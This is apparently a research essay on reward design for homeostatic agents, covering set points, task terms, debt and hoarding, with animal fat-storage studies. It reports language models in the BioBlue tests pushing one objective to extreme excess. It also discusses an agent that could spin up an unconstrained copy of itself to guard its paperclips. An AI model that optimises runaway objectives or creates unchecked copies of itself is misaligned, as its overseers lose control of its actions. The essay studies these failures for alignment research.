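Making up for one step on the gold tile takes about 5 steps on the food tile and 28 on the drink tile, because the food tile drains drink and the drink tile drains food. An agent can therefore spend at most about 3% of its time on gold without running down its stores of food and drink.

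| Over the last 5,000 steps | MORE, gold 0.1 | SFELLA, gold 0.1 | MORE, gold 1.6 | SFELLA, gold 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on the gold tile | 4 | 4 | 40 | 258 |
| Steps on the empty tile | 1,475 | 1,380 | 1,855 | 1,620 |
| Gold | 0.4 | 0.4 | 64 | 413 |
| Food | 0.2 | 0.6 | graph only | about −10 |
| Drink | 7.9 | 8.0 | graph only | about −10 |

At the lowest value, the two agents collected the same tiny amount of gold, and four visits in 5,000 steps may be just random exploration. Smith and his co-authors had expected SFELLA to collect more, and it did once the tile was worth at least 0.2. Their paper gives SFELLA's lead over MORE as 26.6 units of gold at a value of 0.2 and 413.4 at 1.6. However, 258.4 steps at 1.6 would yield 413.4, so that figure is probably SFELLA's total, which would put the lead nearer 350.

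As the gold value increased, MORE's visits to the gold tile rose, peaked at a value between 0.2 and 0.4, and then declined, while the amount of gold it collected kept rising towards a limit. The drift model gives the same pattern for an exponential function, including when the need has MORE's exponential penalty. In that case, the drift is 0 at c = 1, 0.28 at c = 4 and 0.16 at c = 16.

SFELLA's visits kept rising with tile value, but only slightly between 0.8 and 1.6, much as expected from the logarithm. Smith and colleagues think the visits might also fall at still higher values. They would not fall in the model, because under a logarithm a more valuable tile always makes another step there more attractive.

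The paper presents SFELLA's behaviour at 1.6 as a good trade-off, with a large gain in gold for a loss of only about 2 units each of food and drink per 1,000 steps. The trade-off is worse than it looks for an agent with a body, because SFELLA spent 5% of its time on gold, more than the 3% its stores could support, and the loss would continue for as long as it kept digging.

The agent accepted a steady loss of 0.002 a step because its record of past rewards shrinks by 1% a step, so the loss never adds up to more than about 0.2 in that record. A real store losing the same amount would be 10 units lower after 5,000 steps and 100 lower after 50,000.

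The paper's description of the world gives 0.1 food for each step on the food tile and 0.02 drink for each step on the drink tile, but a later passage explaining why SFELLA collected more food than MORE swaps these figures. The first version is probably correct, because it reproduces the reported totals from the time spent on each tile, but then the explanation for the extra food is wrong. The text also states that SFELLA did not hold significantly more food at the lowest gold value, although the paper's table marks that difference as significant.

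The paper's results for the earlier test without gold contain a similar error. According to the text, MORE spent 529 steps on the food and drink tiles combined, but the breakdown by tile shows 10.6% of steps on food and 56.3% on drink. The 529 steps match the food tile alone. The agents therefore spent about a third of their time on the empty tile, not the roughly 90% implied by the text.

### Ways to add a task

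*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes a set of test worlds that includes an enclosure with food, drink and gold. Food and drink have penalties for both shortage and excess, and Pihlakas treats them as safety objectives that unlimited gold should not override. He compares them to the constraints in combinatorial optimization, where problems normally have both constraints and a quantity to maximize.

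The designs below are the main ways to express such a distinction. The table applies each one to the drift model. Strict priority uses a threshold of 1 tolerance, and the last row uses an output target of 4 units with a tolerance of 1 unit.

| Design | Drift at c = 1 | Drift at c = 16 | Output at c = 1 | Output at c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear task term, squared need | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 128 |
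| Logarithmic task term, squared need | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 10.8 |
| Strict priority for the need | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Squared deviation from an output target | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 4.0 |

The linear term is easy to learn from and works well if the designer can be sure that c will stay small. It fails when something makes the work unexpectedly productive, which is also when the agent can gain the most reward by neglecting its needs.

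Pihlakas proposes treating many safety objectives as soft constraints whose weight grows exponentially with the deviation. Combined with a linear task term, this corresponds to the exponential penalty in the first table, where the drift is ln c. Doubling the productivity of the work therefore adds about 0.7 tolerances of drift. The agent is much safer than with a squared penalty, but its drift still has no upper limit.

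The logarithmic term also helps when there are several tasks. One of Pihlakas's test worlds contains gold and silver, and the agent must collect both to score well. An agent that adds the two amounts ignores the silver if gold is easier to get, while one that adds their logarithms divides its time between them. The logarithmic agent produces less, however, and at c = 16 its output is less than a tenth of the linear agent's.

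Giving the need strict priority also puts a firm limit on the drift, but even at c = 0.01 the agent drifts by a full tolerance to gain a hundredth of a unit. A larger problem is that the agent ignores the task while any need is outside its band, so in the enclosure with the failing lamp it would never dig.

Pihlakas suggests that some safety considerations could be hard constraints relative to the task but still be traded off against each other. A designer could do this by summing the needs into one drive, giving that drive a threshold, and ranking it above the task. Food and warmth could then compensate for each other to some extent, but gold could not compensate for either.

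With an output target, the task becomes another homeostatic variable, and the agent chooses the drift

x = 4c / (1 + c²)

The drift is largest when c is 1, where it reaches 2 tolerances, or half the target measured in its own tolerances. Beyond that point, more productive work lets the agent meet the target with less drift, whereas with a linear term it increases the drift. Pihlakas argues that bounded objectives of this kind lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

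The designer has to know how much output is enough, and an ambitious target can make the agent drift further than a linear reward would. At c = 1, the agent with the target drifts four times as far as the linear agent. A symmetric penalty would also give the agent a reason to avoid or even discard a surplus, so it is usually more sensible to penalize only shortfalls.

A designer can add an open-ended term without noticing. In Pihlakas's worlds, the score has a positive entry for food eaten, separate from the penalties for too little and too much food. These entries are useful for recording what the agent did, but if a designer sums them into a reward, food becomes an open-ended objective as well as a need, and the agent will overeat.

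### Tasks that can go below zero

So far the task could only add to the agent's total, but many real tasks can also reduce it, as when a business goes into debt. A logarithm alone cannot handle this, because ln(1 + X) is undefined when the level X is −1 or below. MORE and SFELLA both use an exponential penalty for negative levels.

Pihlakas regards how to combine negative task levels with homeostatic needs as an open question. He wants the task's utility to stay concave below zero, because otherwise an agent with several losing tasks has no reason to balance them. But an exponential penalty on losses can outweigh the penalties on the needs and cause the runaway behaviour that the concave functions were supposed to prevent.

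The drift model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the agent owes D units, earns one unit for each tolerance of drift and has a squared penalty on its need. Its total is

1 − exp(D − x) − x²

With a debt of 5, the agent drifts by 3.2 tolerances, and with a debt of 10 by 7.3, which is fatal. If the need also has an exponential penalty, the agent drifts by half the debt, so a debt above 12 would kill it. A linear penalty on losses, with a slope of 1, would keep the drift at 0.5 whatever the debt. The agent would then have no more reason to deal with a large debt than a small one, and with two debts it would work only on the one that is easier to reduce.

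Ranking the needs above the task would protect the agent from any debt but cause the stalls described above. The designer could instead limit how fast the penalty on losses grows, for instance by making it exponential up to a certain debt and linear beyond it. This keeps some pressure to balance small losses and bounds the drift. The bound is half the maximum slope when c is 1 and rises in proportion to c, so the designer again needs some idea of how productive the work can become.

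### Language models with several objectives

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave similar problems to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten trials of 100 steps each. The models mostly kept a single variable near its set point, but with two independent variables they often managed well for a while and then pushed one far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept raising its consumption until one level was 10,984 units above a target of 100. In another test, the models divided ten units a step between two open-ended objectives with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to one objective from the eleventh step on and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154, whereas an even balance would have been about 615 each. An explicit hint to balance the two helped, but GPT-4o mini still ended one trial with 125 and 1,105. In a separate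 account, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that some trials went well to the end, but that models that began to fail usually did not recover. The researchers suspect that training on linearly added rewards is one cause, which these tests could not check. They published selected failures instead of failure rates, and the reward in the set-point tests included a linear term for consumption, which may have encouraged excess. Both models date from 2024, so the results are little evidence of how newer ones behave.

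## Buffers and hoarding

A designer adds an open-ended objective like gold on purpose, but a stockpile can become one by accident. Suppose the agent in the enclosure has a larder where it can store food for later. The food in its body has a set point, but the amount in the larder does not. The drive depends only on the regulated variables, so it is the same whether the larder holds ten units or ten thousand.

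The larder is a buffer, a stock held outside the regulated variables to cover future shortages. Buffers are useful when, for example, food and water are far apart, because an agent that can carry supplies does not have to overfill its body before each trip. But the set point for food in its body gives the agent no reason to stop filling the larder. Only the drawbacks of holding the stock and the falling value of each additional unit can give it one.

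Rules that protect the worst-off need may encourage hoarding, depending on what "worst" refers to. They might seem to encourage it because an agent that cares most about disasters has the strongest reason to prepare for them.

### Worst variable and worst future

Applied to a homeostatic agent, maximin compares variables, whereas in decision theory it usually means judging an action by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. An agent can do either without the other. It could score each possible future by its largest deviation and then average those scores, or add up the deviations in each future and then prepare for the future with the largest total.

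These agents behave differently in a small model of food shortages. A shortage lasts k days with probability 1/2^k, so half last one day, a quarter last two days, and so on. Each stored unit of food covers one day and carries a holding penalty of 0.1. The loss is the number of uncovered days raised to a power.

Under this distribution, each further unit of stock halves the expected loss. If A is the expected loss with no stock at all, an agent with S units has a total cost of

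0.1 × S + A / 2^S

It should therefore keep adding units while half the remaining expected loss exceeds 0.1. The table gives the best stock for per-unit penalties of 0.1 and 0.01.

| Loss from j uncovered days | Expected loss with no stock | Best stock, cost 0.1 | Chance that this stock runs out | Best stock, cost 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j | 2 | 4 | 6.3% | 7 |
| j² | 6 | 5 | 3.1% | 9 |
| j⁴ | 150 | 10 | 0.1% | 13 |
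| exp(j) − 1 | infinite | no finite stock | | no finite stock |

Steeper power penalties require larger stocks, but the stocks remain modest. With an exponential penalty, each further day of shortage is half as likely as the day before but multiplies the penalty by about 2.7. Longer shortages therefore add more and more to the expected loss, which is infinite however much the agent has stored.

The designer could rule out very long shortages to make the sum finite. The best stock under the exponential penalty is then 13 units if no shortage lasts more than 30 days, 34 if the limit is 100 days, and 116 if it is a year. The stocks for the three powers stay at 4, 5 and 10 under all of these limits. With an exponential penalty, the agent's stock therefore depends on the designer's guess about the longest possible shortage, which is probably what the designer knows least about.

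The result also depends on the tolerance. If each uncovered day moves the agent half a tolerance off target instead of a whole one, the penalty grows by a factor of only 1.6 a day while the probability halves, so the expected penalty is finite, and the best stock is 5. Where long shortages are more common, milder penalties can also have an infinite expected value. For example, if a shortage lasts k days with probability 1/(k(k + 1)), this is true of even the squared penalty at every stock.

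An agent that prepares for the worst possible future ignores how likely each future is. If shortages can last any length of time, no finite stock is enough, whatever the penalty for running out. If they can last at most a year, the agent stores 365 units to cover a shortage with a probability of 1 in 2^365, even when the loss is just the number of uncovered days. An agent that averages over futures would store 4 units.

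### What the worst-variable rule does to a stockpile

If the shortage cuts off food and water together, and each has a separate store, an agent that adds the two plain deviations treats the stores independently and keeps 4 units of each. With squared deviations it keeps 5. An agent that averages over futures but judges each one by its worse variable keeps only 3 of each. An extra unit of food helps this agent only if it also stores an extra unit of water, so it has to give up 0.2 for the same one-day reduction.

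If food spoils and the agent cannot store it, the worst-variable agent stores no water either, because in every shortage food will be at least as far off target as water. An agent that adds the plain deviations still stores 4 units of water. When the shortages of food and water are independent, both agents store 4 units of each.

The worst-variable rule therefore mainly keeps the stocks in proportion, and in this model it never leads to larger stocks than the plain sum does. Soft maximin encourages hoarding much more strongly if the designer uses the sum of exponentials without the logarithm. The logarithmic form grows almost linearly as a single need gets worse, so an agent that uses it stops at 3 units when its other need is on target.

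The root in Keramati and Gutkin's drive has a similar effect. With n = 4 and m = 2, an agent that is short only of food stores 5 units instead of 10, but it still protects its worst-off need as strongly as it would without the root.

### Precautionary saving

In economics, precautionary saving is saving that people do because their future income is uncertain. Whether an agent saves in this way depends on how the value of an extra unit of a resource changes with the shortage, and squared penalties are a special case.

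Suppose an agent should eat 10 units of food a day and can save food for later days. Its penalty each day is the squared difference between 10 and the amount it eats. It gathers 8 units on the first day, either 4 or 12 with equal probability on the second, and 8 on the third.

If the agent can also borrow food and repay it from later days, it saves nothing on the first day, just as it would if the second day were certain to bring 8. The gamble raises its expected penalty but doesn't change its best plan. With a squared penalty, the value of an extra unit rises linearly with the shortage, so its higher value after a bad day and lower value after a good day average out to its value when 8 is certain. Control engineers use this result, called certainty equivalence, when they design controllers for a noisy system as if it had no noise.

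If the agent cannot borrow from later days, it saves 0.57 units on the first day, because after a bad second day it would want to borrow from the third and could not. With fourth powers, it saves 0.84 units even when it can borrow, because the value of an extra unit then rises faster and faster as the shortage grows.

An agent with squared penalties will normally still keep a buffer, because its food stock cannot fall below zero. A similar limit explains why the optimal stock in the shortage model is 4 units even when the loss is just the number of uncovered days, because surplus stock in one shortage cannot make up for uncovered days in another. Credit, insurance or a neighbour who lends food can therefore replace part of a hoard.

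### Fat as a buffer

Animals face the same problem with body fat, which covers periods when they find no food. Lima (1986) points out in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions* that a bird that only had to avoid starvation should be as fat as possible. Wild birds stay leaner than that, and the usual explanation is that heavier birds are easier for predators to catch.

In *Fatness and fitness*, Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016) modelled an animal that chooses at each step whether to forage or rest in a safe refuge, to minimize its total risk of death from starvation and predation. A predator is three times as likely to kill the animal when its reserves are full as when it has none. The best policy is to forage when reserves are at 19 units or less and rest above that. This set point follows from the two risks and was not specified in advance. Without predators, the threshold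 became very high.

In the model, the chance of starving falls steeply as reserves grow and then flattens, while the risk from predators rises slowly. Storing too much therefore harms the animal much less than storing too little. The shortage model has the same asymmetry. With squared losses, holding 3 units instead of the best stock of 5 raises the total loss by 0.36, while holding 7 raises it by only 0.06. An agent that is unsure how long shortages last has good reason to err on the high side, so a somewhat oversized stock is only weak evidence of a faulty aggregation rule.

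The insurance hypothesis applies this reasoning to animals, including people, and proposes that they have evolved to store more fat when their food supply is unpredictable. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) reviews the tests. In one experiment, researchers took food away from starlings for five hours at random times on five days a week. By week 19, these birds were about 2.7% heavier than birds with constant access, although they had eaten slightly less. Several other experiments with starlings found gains of about 3%, but zebra finches showed no such effect. The effect also depends on how severe the food restriction is, since starlings gained weight when their feeding time fell by 29% and lost weight when it fell by 40%.

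Most of these experiments could not separate irregular food from unpredictable food. In *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025) gave 16 starlings the same irregular schedule. For half of them, the inside of the food bowl turned green an hour before the food disappeared. For the other half, the colour did not predict when the food would disappear. Both groups gained weight over 32 days, by about 1.9% on average. The birds without a reliable signal were heavier once the researchers allowed for how recently each bird had gone without food. Parker and colleagues had also predicted that these birds would gain weight faster, but they did not, so the experiment only partly supports the hypothesis.

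The evidence about people is less direct. A meta-analysis cited by Bateson and Pepper found that food insecurity was associated with 21% higher odds of being overweight or obese, and with about 50% higher odds among women in high-income countries. Poverty could cause both food insecurity and excess weight. *Food Insecurity and Adolescent Obesity in the United States* reports a link with moderate food insecurity but none with severe insecurity, and takes this as a sign that poor diet is the main cause. Another explanation, suggested by the starlings that lost weight under the harsher schedule, is that an animal cannot build up reserves when food is too scarce.

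Some animals also store food outside their bodies. According to *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior*, Syrian hamsters deprived of food hoard more instead of eating more, while they burn fat and use less energy. Voles responded more flexibly in *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation*, eating more or hoarding more depending on their surroundings. Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, argues that birds that hide food can carry less fat. Hidden food does not slow a bird down, so it avoids one of the drawbacks that limit body fat.

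### Would a homeostatic agent hoard?

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to have little reason to hoard. An agent tasked with making 100 paperclips makes roughly that many and then rests, because once all its variables are in range it has nothing left to improve. In an addendum, he grants that instrumental objectives, such as accumulating money or building guarantees against future risks, could be unbounded. An agent cannot eat next month's meals today, but it can collect the means to buy them, with no set point at which to stop. He expects diminishing returns and the agent's other homeostatic objectives to limit such stockpiling.

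These positions are compatible because they concern different agents. An agent that responds only to its present deviations does nothing at its set points, so it never builds a buffer and is unprepared for shortages. An agent that counts future deviations has a reason to store more whenever a shortage might outlast its supplies, which is always possible in the model. Diminishing returns limit the second agent's stock if the loss is a moderate power of the shortage, but not if the penalty grows faster than the probability of long shortages falls. Pihlakas himself favours penalties that grow steeply for safety objectives.

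A reader's comment on Pihlakas's post raises a related problem. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and dislikes effort will not build a fortress around the bin, but with little effort it could run a copy of itself that lacks this dislike, and the copy would keep working to make the paperclips more secure. Pihlakas replies that building walls also has diminishing returns, that the copy's side effects count against the agent's other objectives, and that someone will probably collect the paperclips anyway, so the agent doesn't need to guard them forever.

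The model gives his reply some support. When the loss is simply the number of uncovered days, cutting the cost of a stored unit a thousandfold raises the best stock only from 4 to 14. But this result assumes that each further day of shortage is half as likely as the last. Threats such as theft or sabotage may not become rarer so quickly, in which case a nearly free helper could justify a very large fortress.

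### Limiting the stock

A designer can penalize the agent for what it stores, give the stock its own set point, cap the penalty for a shortage, or have the agent stop storing once the risk of running out is small enough. The next table shows the stock under each remedy. The last two columns are for a case where the chance that a shortage is still going halves only every four days, as if the climate had changed after the designer chose the settings.

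| Remedy | Stock, halving daily | Stock, halving every four days | Chance of running out, halving every four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding cost of 0.1, squared loss | 5 | 28 | 0.8% |
| Set point of 5 on the stock | 5 | 5 | 42% |
| Exponential loss, capped after four uncovered days, holding cost of 0.1 | 6 | 24 | 1.6% |
| Store until the risk of running out is below 1% | 7 | 27 | 0.9% |

Holding costs let the agent adapt its stock, provided that its expected loss is finite, but they are not very effective at reducing the stock. With a fourth-power loss, raising the holding cost tenfold lowers the stock only from 10 units to 7. With an uncapped exponential loss, no holding cost is high enough to limit the stock. The designer also has to penalize holding anything that can serve as a buffer, since an agent penalized for storing food but not money will save money.

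A set point on the stock is the simplest protection against hoarding, but it prevents the agent from adapting its stock to changing conditions. The agent with a set point of 5 would run out of food in 42% of the longer shortages, and would have a reason not to prepare even if it foresaw one. It may also shift its effort to things the set point does not cover, such as a stronger lock on the larder.

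Capping the penalty makes even exponential losses safe to average, because rare, very long shortages can no longer dominate the sum. But as with the capped temperature penalty, the agent ignores any harm beyond the cap, so once it expects to reach the cap, it has no reason to ration what is left. A cap also works badly with worst-case planning. If shortages have no maximum length, the worst future reaches the cap however much the agent has stored, so the agent avoids the holding cost by storing nothing.

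The limit on risk adapts well and does not depend on the shape of the penalty, but this also means the agent ignores how bad a shortage would be once its supplies ran out. The agent also has to estimate the probabilities of rare, long shortages, for which it will have the fewest observations. If it overestimates them, it will hoard even though it is only trying to stay within the limit.
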